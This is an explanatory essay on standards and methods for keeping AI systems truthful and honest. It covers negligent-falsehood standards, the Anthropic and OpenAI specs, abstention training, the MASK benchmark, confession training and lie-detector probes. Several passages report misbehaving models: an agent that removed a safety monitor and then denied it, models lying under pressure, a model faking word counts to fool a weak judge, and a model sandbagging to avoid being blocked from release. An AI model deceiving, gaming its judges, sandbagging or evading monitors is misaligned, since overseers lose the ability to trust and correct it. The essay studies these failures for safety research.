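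### Doubting true reports

Machine-written falsehoods can also make people reject accurate news. Politicians can exploit this by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, a tactic known as the liar's dividend. Simon and colleagues reply that politicians did this long before generative AI, and that its success depends more on partisanship than on technology. They are more concerned that exaggerated warnings about AI could reduce trust in accurate news.

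Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Afterwards, participants called more online news false but were no better at distinguishing false reports from true ones.

Researchers separate these effects with signal detection analysis. One common measure of the ability to distinguish is

d′ = z(share of false reports called false) − z(share of true reports called false)

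where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a reader calls 70 percent of false reports and 30 percent of true ones false, which gives a d′ of about 1.05. After a warning, the figures rise to 80 and 42 percent. The value of d′ is unchanged, so the reader has only become more suspicious. If 50 of every 1,000 reports are false, the reader now catches five more of them and wrongly rejects 114 more true ones. These figures are invented, but the cost will be high whenever most news is true.

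Readers may already be too skeptical. In a study by Spitale and colleagues, participants wrongly rejected 22 percent of true tweets and wrongly believed only 9 percent of false ones. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that telling people AI wrote a message does not make it less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026).

Researchers who judge a countermeasure only by how far it lowers belief in false text can mistake general suspicion for success. A fairer test also measures belief in true reports. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) measures the gap between how believable people find true and false claims. In its tests with language models as stand-ins for readers, GPT-4o-mini played 50 different people. A briefing on the strategies of misinformation widened the gap from 0.28 to 1.66 points,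 raising belief in true claims and lowering belief in false ones. A person may not apply such a briefing as consistently as a model does.

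## What a commitment to truthfulness would require

Readers who are taught to be suspicious also come to disbelieve some accurate news. Evans and colleagues instead place the responsibility on AI systems and the companies behind them. They propose that a system should avoid stating falsehoods, especially those an AI system could have recognised.

Ideally, AI systems would be broadly truthful. They would avoid misleading people with true statements as well as false ones, answer clearly and be open about the limits of their knowledge. But these qualities are vague, so if a rule required them, developers could not tell in advance what it demanded and outsiders could not fairly judge who had broken it. A rule against harmful falsehoods would also be hard to apply, because someone would have to trace how each statement affected the people who heard it, and people who never discover a deception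 do not report it. A narrower rule against false statements concerns only the words, regardless of why the system produced them or how the listener reacted, and a system can almost always comply by staying silent.

### Truthful, honest and undeluded

Evans and colleagues define three properties. In their notation, S is any statement, and the arrow can be read as "only if":

Truthful: states(S) ⇒ S is true

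Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ S is true

Suppose someone asked a chatbot who the pope was in late May 2025, about three weeks after Leo XIV succeeded Francis. The table shows which conditions the chatbot's answer and belief would satisfy.

| Chatbot believes | Chatbot answers | Truthful? | Honest? | Undeluded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Leo | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Francis | Francis | No | Yes | No |
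| Leo | Francis | No | No | Yes |
| Francis | Leo | Yes | No | No |

The last row looks odd, but a chatbot trained to agree with people could end up there if the person asking had already mentioned Pope Leo.

A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and all its beliefs are true. A truthful system is not necessarily honest, as the last row shows. But a system would need extraordinary luck to make thousands of true statements it didn't believe, so Evans and colleagues regard a fully truthful system as almost certain to be honest.

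A system that had no beliefs and never answered would satisfy all three conditions, so developers have to aim for usefulness as well. Perfect truthfulness is impossible, because nobody can make many statements without ever being wrong. Complete honesty may be achievable, since a system can be honest and still be wrong.

### Why the standard ignores beliefs

Copilot named the wrong pope in the EBU's test. Anyone can check that the answer was false, but it is much harder to tell whether Copilot believed it, or whether anything in the software counts as a belief.

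Evans and colleagues suggest that a good method of attributing beliefs to a system would identify beliefs that predict its competent behaviour and correspond to the computations behind that behaviour. They doubt that anyone could apply such a method to every system. A company that wanted its software to lie could make it too opaque for outsiders to interpret. Training could also make a system opaque without anyone intending it, if the system scored higher when nobody could detect its dishonesty.

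A company can arguably lie through an honest spokesperson, if she sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false. A network of AI programs could mislead people in the same way, even if no single program stated anything it did not believe. Under a truthfulness standard, a company that built most of the network could still be responsible for the result.

Rewarding honesty alone can encourage false beliefs. A sales system might earn points for every hat it sells and lose points for stating anything it does not believe. If exaggeration sells hats, the system can earn more points and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the exaggeration. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. A developer could also induce it deliberately, perhaps by changing the system's beliefs only during a sales conversation.

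Later experiments give this argument mixed support. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models became more likely to accept fabricated evidence as real. The assistant in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop mostly kept its apparent beliefs, so a working test of honesty would have detected its dishonesty. Strategic delusion should appear when training penalises dishonesty, but neither experiment included such a penalty.

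Evans and colleagues would still use honesty as supporting evidence. Certifiers could approve kinds of system whose beliefs they knew how to read. If that were the only route to approval, it might rule out so many designs that few developers would take part.

### From falsehood to negligent falsehood

A rule that simply forbade falsehoods would be unworkable, because people often do not know whether a statement is false. Evans and colleagues therefore begin with suspected falsehoods, meaning statements unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable risk depends on the subject and the wording. A statement with a 60 percent chance of being true could still be unacceptable if the system presented it as certain.

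Some suspected falsehoods are nobody's fault, since the information available at the time may have supported the claim or the subject may be too hard for current AI. The standard therefore covers only negligent falsehoods, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised the problem.

The comparison is with AI systems in general, not with the one that made the statement. If companies could excuse a falsehood by showing that their own system was too weak to avoid it, they would have a reason to use systems that were weak or seemed weak.

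Evans and colleagues give the example of a system that sells hats and tells customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light. The hats block only UVB, but most of the ultraviolet light that reaches the ground is UVA. An evaluator could give other sales systems the same information and ask them about the same hats. If almost all of them gave a much more accurate answer, or said they did not know, the original claim would be negligent.

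This test breaks down when no similar systems exist, or when every hat seller trains its system on sales and they all exaggerate. Evans and colleagues offer an alternative for such cases. Evaluators give the statement an accuracy score from 0 to 1, using everything they can find out. A group of benchmark AI systems, designed for accuracy but with limited resources, also scores it. The statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Here is how the claim about the hats might fare with a threshold of 0.5 and invented scores:

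| Situation | Evaluators' score | Benchmark systems' score | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product information mentions only UVB | 0.1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| A laboratory wrongly certified the hats, and the mistake came out later | 0.1 | 0.9 | No |
| The hats really do block almost all ultraviolet light, but the benchmark systems doubt it | 0.9 | 0.4 | No |

Evaluators could score an ambiguous statement separately under each meaning, then weight the scores by how likely a listener is to understand it that way. For example, "Mount Everest is the world's biggest mountain" is true if "biggest" means tallest but false if it means largest by volume.

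Some negligent falsehoods are also much worse than others. If evaluators added up the inaccuracy of everything a system said, ten statements with an accuracy of 0.8 would count for 10 × 0.2 = 2, twice as much as one blatant falsehood with an accuracy of 0. Evans and colleagues suggest correcting for this by measuring each statement's falsity as

(1 − accuracy)ᵃ

where a higher value of a gives more weight to severe falsehoods. With a = 3, the ten minor inaccuracies count for only 0.08, while the blatant falsehood still counts for 1.

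### Tightening the standard over time

Evans and colleagues would start by having AI systems avoid claims that any well-informed person would judge obviously far from the truth. They think this would prevent much of the harm, and that developers could manage it because a system does not have to answer every question. It only has to recognise when it is unsure, and then abstain or admit its doubt.

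The standard would become stricter as evaluators replaced the benchmark systems with better ones, which would recognise more falsehoods. Evaluators could also raise the threshold, so that a claim both sides scored at 0.4 would pass a threshold of 0.3 but fail one of 0.5. Without such changes the rule would offer less protection each year, since more capable systems would find more ways to mislead people without breaking it. Standards could also differ by subject, with stricter ones for legal information than for television recommendations.

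Current models could already meet a fairly demanding commitment to truthfulness on some questions. If most leading systems guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon did in Artificial Analysis' tests, evaluators could treat a confident wrong guess as negligent.

### Contested questions

Informed people disagree on some questions, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, without anyone having made an obvious mistake. Evaluators would penalise a system for stating flatly that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but would allow it to say that minimum wages do not seem to eliminate many jobs in most places and that many people interpret the evidence differently.

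A claim can be overconfident even if it includes a percentage. Evans and colleagues imagine a system announcing that it has considered all the evidence and that God is exactly 72 percent likely to exist. The announcement implies that listeners need not look any further, so evaluators could penalise it without knowing whether 72 percent was too high or too low.

A system could even say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that most people and almost every scientist disagree. Evans and colleagues want to allow unpopular views because the accepted view is sometimes wrong. Allowing them also limits the damage if the people who judge what is false make mistakes or come under political pressure.

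Many contested questions depend on simpler ones that people can settle. A system can report what surveys of economists have found about the minimum wage without taking a side. It could still pick surveys that favor one side, but the user could ask whether other surveys had reached a different result.

Allowing systems to hedge creates a loophole, because a system could add caveats to every statement, much as companies protect themselves with long terms of service that hardly anyone reads. Evans and colleagues reply that people see terms of service once but would see the caveats in every answer, and would prefer systems that used fewer. Such systems would also be more informative, because a statement without a caveat has to be closer to the truth to meet the standard.

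This reply is plausible for chatbots that people choose for themselves. The guessing rates in Artificial Analysis' tests suggest that several leading developers have so far erred towards too much confidence. The reply is weaker for a company's sales assistant, which customers do not choose and whose caveats they may ignore.

A caveat can also come too late, as Meta AI's did in NPR's test. Evans and colleagues accept that hedging may not protect people from a skilled deceiver, and suggest that a system could be required to state the accepted view whenever its own claims differ from it.

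### Misleading people with true statements

The narrow standard permits paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as when a financial adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. This gap is serious because, in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop, paltering did more damage than unsupported claims.

Evans and colleagues try to close this gap with truthfulness amplification, asking a system questions that would reveal whether an earlier statement was misleading. A customer could ask the adviser's chatbot whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind about the fund. If the risks are high, the true answer is yes. A chatbot that answered no would then be stating a falsehood that other systems could recognise and evaluators could penalise. Evans and colleagues hope people would treat a refusal to answer as a warning.

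The customer could also ask the system what a third party would think of the conversation. Evans and colleagues imagine a firm of "AI Auditors" that investigates conversations and publishes its judgements. Given enough of these judgements, a system could predict whether the auditors would find the last three minutes of a conversation misleading, and evaluators could check the prediction.

Questions about the system itself are less useful. If someone asks a chatbot whether it chose a statement to persuade them, the answer depends on its internal workings, and it is difficult to determine what a system believes. Asking what an outside investigation would find avoids this problem.

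Follow-up questions can also catch ordinary mistakes. Suppose a system's first answer is wrong 10 percent of the time, and each follow-up question has an independent 80 percent chance of exposing the error. After two follow-ups, the share of answers that are wrong without the user noticing is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.004

or 0.4 percent. Even repeating a question can expose a guess, as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday did. But errors are often not independent. A chatbot that relies on one false web page may answer every follow-up from that page.

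Amplification also depends on people asking follow-up questions. Participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell when a chatbot was misleading them, so many would have seen no reason to ask. Evans and colleagues suggest training a program to question systems during testing, and a similar program could ask questions on users' behalf during real conversations. Follow-up questions would not help someone reading a machine-written article, because the reader has no chatbot to ask.

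A system must also not lie to protect an earlier lie. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) mentions a recent failure of this kind, in which one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. To test for this, Evans and colleagues would have evaluators find questions that a system answers falsely, ask it about related facts, and check whether it gives its best answers and changes its mind or instead defends the mistake.

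### Fiction, role-play and personas

A general standard of truthfulness would need a rule for telling when a false statement is acceptable. A novel, for example, contains many false statements but does not deceive its readers. Evans and colleagues do not want every AI system to be truthful, and they note that researchers may need untruthful ones to study.

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave. The document distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views. Its honesty norms apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude may write a persuasive essay, play a character, or lie when a user asks it to as part of a game. It can also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is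 describing a practice.

Companies that build products on Claude can give it another name and personality. It may decline to reveal which model it is, but it must not deny being Claude, and it must not claim to be human when someone sincerely asks.

The distinction between performance and sincere assertion works while only the model and the person who requested the text see it. If that person requests a fake news report as a performance and then publishes it, readers take it as sincere. DC Weekly's operators used GPT-3 in much this way. Askell and Carlsmith leave such requests to Claude's rules on avoiding harm, because the honesty rules cover only what Claude itself asserts. A truthfulness standard would also have to apply to the published text, and Evans and colleagues' scheme would then hold the operator responsible for the falsehoods it had requested.

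### What Anthropic and OpenAI commit to

Under the heading "Truthful", Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true. Evans and colleagues would call this honesty. Askell and Carlsmith also write that Claude avoids stating falsehoods, which is an aim of truthfulness, but their definition depends on what Claude believes.

Anthropic's other honesty rules go well beyond the narrow standard. Claude should not tell white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. It should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, so the chatbot selling the fund would break Anthropic's rules even though it states nothing false. Deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy also count as dishonest, which makes it somewhat harder to satisfy the rules by adding endless caveats. Askell and Carlsmith want honesty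 to work almost like an absolute rule, though dishonesty is not among Claude's absolute prohibitions.

An outside evaluator would find these broader rules hard to apply. Askell and Carlsmith discuss someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude should not simply answer that nothing could have been done, but it may stress that things look clearer in hindsight and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. This answer is kind, and most people would probably accept it, but it emphasizes some facts over others, so an evaluator would have to decide whether it left a false impression. Evans and colleagues chose a narrower rule to avoid such judgements.

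OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. OpenAI introduced the current version, which is organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

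Most of this is also about honesty, despite the word "truthful". Checking what a model knows and how sure it is requires looking inside it, but a record of its actions can show that its account of them is false. When the OpenAI agent denied removing the safety monitor, people could see that the denial was untrue without knowing what the agent believed. On this one subject, a model's own actions, OpenAI commits to truthfulness in a form that outsiders could check if they had the records.

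Constantin reports that the Spec also tells the model not to say what it thinks people want to hear, and to approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, already included a principle called "Seek the truth together", under which models should avoid steering users with an agenda. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the latest version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. He sees a larger difference between OpenAI, which relies on rules of action, and Anthropic, which emphasises character.

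OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave, but OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. The wrong guesses that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra made in Artificial Analysis' tests were untruthful, but they were dishonest only if the models answered despite some internal sign of doubt. A test that marks answers right or wrong cannot detect whether that happened.

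### One news paragraph under both kinds of rule

Take the invented water company that tested 400 homes for lead and found two above the legal limit. Suppose a news site has a chatbot write a report from the company's press release, with access to the web:

> Tests of 400 homes found two with too much lead. The company has replaced the pipes in both homes. The town has had no cases of lead poisoning this year. The tap water is completely safe. Results for another 200 homes will come out on May 12.

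The press release mentions that all 400 homes are new, and lead pipes are mostly found in old ones. It also claims that the company replaced both sets of pipes, but the town's public records show only one replacement. The health department's register listed no cases of lead poisoning when the chatbot wrote the report, but a laboratory found one a week later by retesting an old sample. The chatbot's internal probabilities suggest it was unsure whether the water was safe. The chatbot made up the date in May, which happens to be right.

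| Statement | Truthfulness standard | Honesty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two of 400 homes had too much lead | Passes, because it is true | Passes, because the chatbot believed it |
| The company replaced both sets of pipes | Fails if similar systems would have checked the records | Passes, because the chatbot believed the press release |
| No cases of lead poisoning | Passes, because nobody could have known it was false | Passes |
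| The water is completely safe | Fails, because the evidence does not support such confidence | Fails, because the chatbot was unsure |
| Results on May 12 | Passes, because the date is right | Fails, because the chatbot presented a guess as a fact |

The chatbot repeated a convenient source's claim about the pipes in good faith. A rule that only requires a chatbot to say what it believes gives its developer no reason to make it check such claims. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, so a model that fully met Claude's constitution might have written that, according to the company, the pipes had been replaced.

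The invented date shows the opposite weakness, because a lucky guess passes a test of truthfulness. But a chatbot that regularly invented dates would soon fail if evaluators checked a large sample of its statements.

The opening sentence may do the most harm, because it could reassure people in old houses whose water nobody has tested. It passes both tests in the table, but would break Anthropic's rule against selective emphasis if the chatbot left out the homes' age to make the results look better. Under the narrow standard, an editor would have to ask the chatbot whether a day's research into the water tests would change a reader's mind. A truthful chatbot would say yes and could then explain why. The editor could change the sentence to "Tests of 400 new homes, where lead pipes are rare, found two with too much lead."

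## How systems are trained and built to keep to the truth

No single method would have fixed every sentence in the water company report. A chatbot that read only checked articles would not have taken the claim about the pipes from a press release, and one trained to abstain might have left out the invented date. Evans and colleagues expected truthfulness standards to gain wide acceptance only if truthful systems were available and practical. The detail and correct answers lost with each method therefore matter as well as the errors it removes.

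### Answering only from vetted articles

ChatEurope, a news site run by a group of European media organisations, has a chatbot that answers questions from the partner organisations' articles and links to its sources. It looks up the articles in a database that editors have put together and does not search the open web. The articles are in seven languages, and the chatbot answers in all 24 official languages of the EU.

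Vetted sources did not guarantee good answers. Soon after ChatEurope opened in July 2025, The Decoder published an article headlined "EU funded ChatEurope news chatbot delivers outdated and incorrect answers". The German broadcaster DW, one of the partners, rejected that description and said its team had been testing and refining the chatbot since the launch. Even articles from good newspapers go out of date, so a closed collection needs constant updating.

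APA-OTS's *ChatEurope zieht Bilanz* (December 2026) describes what the ChatEurope team learned from 16 months and about 89,700 messages. The main difficulty was getting the language model to rely on the articles rather than on its training data. The team began with the fastest model available, but its answers left out details from the articles, and a slower model did clearly better. Questions that named a topic, a place and a period got the best answers, while vaguer questions were more likely to bring up articles from the wrong period. Some translations still get the names of people and places wrong.

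The team concluded that the method works when the articles contain the answer. Often they do not, because people ask about their own circumstances, such as how a rule applies to someone who has moved to another EU country. About 12 percent of questions asked for an explanation and 8 percent for a summary of current events. Only about 1 percent asked the chatbot to check a fact or a rumour, so a vetted chatbot may get few chances to correct false claims. These lessons come from the builders' own experience, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of error rates with an ordinary chatbot would be.

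A larger collection can answer more questions. NewsGuard's chatbot uses about 12,000 sources that its journalists have rated as generally reliable, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*. Its accuracy depends on those ratings, and a generally reliable newspaper can still print false information, such as a list of books that do not exist. Evans and colleagues anticipated that retrieval from trusted sources would move much of the problem of truthfulness to the people who choose the sources, and that a system would be less useful if it refused every question its sources did not closely cover. They also expected choosing sources to get harder as AI systems wrote more of the web.

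### Rewarding accurate claims

Reinforcement learning on clicks can teach a model to write falsehoods, but the same technique can also work against them if the score penalises false claims. In current versions, software splits each answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one, and calculates

precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring precision alone would favour very short answers, since a model that makes one safe claim scores 100 percent. One method described in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) therefore adds credit for the number of supported claims and for relevance. Relevance is included because an answer can be very detailed and highly accurate without addressing the question, as in an example described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025).

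Suppose someone asks why the water company tested 400 homes, and a model tries three answers. The figures and weights are invented.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Plus 0.02 per supported claim | Plus 1 if relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant sentence | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.02 |
| A full, relevant answer | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| A long history of lead pipes | 29 of 30 | 0.97 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

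The full answer scores highest only when all three terms are counted. It does so despite its false claim, but leaving that claim out would raise its score to 2.18, so the training still rewards accuracy. If detail earned more credit, a model could raise its score by adding claims it was unsure about.

A stricter rule gives a reward only if the check finds no error anywhere in the answer. The model then cannot offset a falsehood by adding safe facts, but in this example only the single sentence would earn a reward. Developers who use this rule have to make sure the model keeps giving detail.

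Checking answers is slow and expensive because training needs scores for a very large number of them. Asking a language model to judge an answer without looking anything up is faster, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* found even the best models unreliable at this because they hallucinate too. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids web searches during training by preparing in advance a checklist of facts that a good answer should contain, and by training a separate model to estimate whether claims are true. Methods that do search the web can be misled by data voids, as chatbots can.

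### Training a model to abstain

Telling a model to be careful has little effect. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned leading models of severe penalties for wrong answers to questions in mathematics, medicine and science, but the models still almost never abstained. The researchers then trained models using the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and deducts λ points for an error. In experiments on logic puzzles, models trained with a low λ answered aggressively, and raising λ made them more cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) achieved similar control over caution by changing the reward for "I don't know".

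The penalty has a simple interpretation. If a model abstains on 100 questions that it would each have had a chance p of getting right, it loses about 100p correct answers and avoids 100(1 − p) errors:

| Chance of being right | Correct answers lost | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 75% | 75 | 25 | 3 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 9 |

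Abstaining raises the score whenever the number in the last column is below the penalty, λ, so λ is the most correct answers the developer is willing to lose to avoid one error. A developer might set it at 9 for a legal chatbot and below 1 for a chatbot that recommends films.

The best recent results suggest that models can be trained to hallucinate less while losing very few correct answers. *KARL* (2026) trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 19,200 factual questions. Compared with prompting alone, the training cut the hallucination rate by 38.6 percent for Llama 3.1 and 20.3 percent for Qwen2.5, and raised accuracy by 4.0 and 3.3 percent, respectively.

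A net gain can hide losses, however. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly before training and 52 afterwards may have learned ten new answers and stopped giving eight old ones. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) separates the questions the original model got right from those it got wrong. It then measures how many of the first group the trained model still answers correctly, and how many of the second it abstains from answering.

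Simpler training loses correct answers. When *KARL* used a three-way reward for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, accuracy dropped sharply early in training. While a model is still getting most questions wrong, "I don't know" scores better than almost anything else it tries, so it can start abstaining on questions it is able to answer. *KARL* calls this the abstention trap. Its results come from small models and questions with short, fixed answers, and fast-moving news would be a harder test.

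### Lying under pressure

Abstention training helps when a model does not know the answer, but not when it has the right answer and gives a different one. MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests for this second fault. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses "lie" in roughly the traditional sense, which depends on what the speaker believes. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when it is not pressured to say otherwise.

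Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to state something false, perhaps because it is writing a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
2. In separate conversations, the model gets the same factual question three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that its answers are consistent.
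3. Another AI model extracts the claim from each reply, and ordinary software compares them. If the statement under pressure differs from the neutral answer, it counts as a lie. If the neutral answer differs from the facts, the model is inaccurate, whether or not it lied.

In some examples, the prompt supplies the fact, so no neutral question is needed. In one, the model plays a spokesperson for a drug company whose painkiller may be contaminated, and its manager wants it to talk about a packaging defect. When a customer asks why the company recalled the product, a model that blames the packaging is lying.

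The lie rate ranged from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5 percent. None of the leading models reported was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of cases, because they also evaded many questions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more (a correlation of −0.60 with honesty).

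MASK's scoring method may explain part of that second correlation. A model with no consistent belief about a fact cannot contradict itself, so MASK does not count its answer as a lie. Small models know less, so they benefit from this more often. A model that evaded every question would also get a perfect honesty score.

All of these models came out in early 2025 or before. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a project by one researcher, tested seven newer models on the benchmark's public examples. Most of them fitted the old pattern or did worse, but two were far more honest than expected for their size and were also among the most accurate. This is encouraging because it suggests that dishonesty under pressure depends on how developers train a model and isn't simply a result of greater ability.

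Researchers can also make a model more honest without retraining it. In activation steering, they add a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering raised the MASK honesty score of Llama-3.3-70B from 53.6 to 81.2 percent. The gain was smaller in scenarios that encouraged the model to make up statistics, which is a serious weakness in a system that writes news.

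Some of these answers may not be lies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in MASK, which include requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. Under Anthropic's constitution, some answers to these requests might count as performances rather than lies.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to get a model to admit when it has misbehaved. A version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request as usual, and is then prompted to write a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it met each one, and anything it was unsure about. During training, a second model scores this report only for honesty. The score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that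 it cheated.

In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It failed, but printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had succeeded. In its confession, it reported that the counts were wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. OpenAI describes this as a share of all answers, so the model must have failed to confess a larger share of its violations. If it had broken its instructions in 40 percent of cases, for example, it would have hidden or missed 11 percent of the violations.

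In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a model's confessions about its own behavior from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an instruction, when before it might have said it was unsure. The model may not have become more honest, because a more thorough confession would also mention more violations. Results got worse on one test, in which the model had deliberately answered questions wrongly because a high score would have stopped its release. It often admitted the wrong answers but left out the reason.

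Most of the missed violations came from confusion, where the model had not detected its mistake, so confessions are a weak defence against sincere errors. A chatbot that had picked up a false death toll from an old article would not confess the error, because it would not have detected it. It might report that it had made up a date, if its internal activity marked the date as a guess. A newspaper editor could use such a report to decide which sentences to check first, but the report would not remove the false sentence from the draft.

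### Reading beliefs from internal activity

A confession is more text from the same model, so it could also be a lie. A lie detector would examine the model's internal activity instead of its text. The usual kind is a probe, a small program that researchers train on activity recorded while the model answers honestly and while it lies on instruction. The probe learns which patterns distinguish the two and can then score a new answer.

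Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors for the UK AI Security Institute. Earlier tests had often used models trained to say false things, without establishing that the models still believed the truth. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit that showed up in their written reasoning. One was trained to believe that the user was a woman and to deny it. It used the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender.

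The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing would score 0.50.

| What the detector examines | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Internal activity when the model then answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| The model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

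Two of the three detectors were close to useless on the models trained to lie. A fourth method, in which GPT-5.5 Pro read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on them. That score overstates how well the method works, because Cooney and colleagues had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but may be useful alongside other evidence. On models that were only told to lie, detection improved as the models became more capable.

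Even a detector that works needs a very low false alarm rate. An earlier paper reported that its probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the paper's code, and after correction the probe caught 73.2 percent. If 100 of every 10,000 answers were lies, the probe would catch 73 of them and wrongly flag 99 honest answers.

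Probes may also respond to something other than truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight probes would still flag falsehoods when models played characters who believed them, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many did not. Several had learned to detect whether the model was following its instructions, or how likely its wording was, because both had correlated with truth in the training examples.

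Detectors that read only the conversation have a similar problem with unfamiliar lies. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a detector rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Training raised this from 60 to 95 percent for kinds of lie the detector had seen, but the figure was only 70 to 75 percent for new kinds. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model with no special training, scored 98 to 99 percent when simply asked. It was also difficult to establish which answers were lies. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information, about a quarter of them changed.

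Developers could use a detector during training and penalise whatever it flags. *Avoiding AI Deception* warns that this can teach a model to evade the detector, though it can also make the model honest.

### When the model knows more than its judges

All these methods need a person or a program to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues saw that this limits any system trained on human judgement. If human judges are wrong about 10 percent of the claims they rate, a model that always tells the truth would agree with them 90 percent of the time. A model that predicted their opinions perfectly would agree with them every time, so training on their ratings would favour it. The judges could not discover the difference from their own ratings, because the two models behave identically wherever the judges are right.

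The problem grows with the model's knowledge. Evans and colleagues compare the judges to a hunter-gatherer asked to evaluate the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. A chatbot trained on that person's approval would learn to deny the claim.

OpenAI deliberately produced a small version of this failure. It trained a model to write sentences of set lengths, with a weaker model that was bad at counting as the judge. The weak judge's ratings went up while the true accuracy, as measured by a stronger judge, went down. One trick the model learned was to print a false word count after each sentence. But its confessions, which the same weak judge scored, became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures in them.

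Barak and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to check an answer compared with a confession. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge, trying to fool the judge brings a higher expected reward. In the confession, the model can point to the exact sentence with the wrong number of words, and even a poor judge can confirm that. Honesty then brings the higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. This works for faults that are easy to demonstrate once pointed out. It helps less with a disputed claim about history or economics, where the judge may reject the evidence as well as the conclusion.

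Another approach uses AI to help the judges. Evans and colleagues suggest combining several AI evaluators built by different developers from different data. If five evaluators were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 94 percent of the time. But many models learn from the same web pages, and if all five had learned the same misconception, the majority vote would be wrong.

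In a more ambitious proposal, called bootstrapping, a person evaluates claims with the help of many copies of an AI system. Developers train the next version to imitate these assisted evaluations, and copies of it then help the person in the next round. Each round could in principle handle harder claims than the last, but it could also repeat the errors of the previous one.

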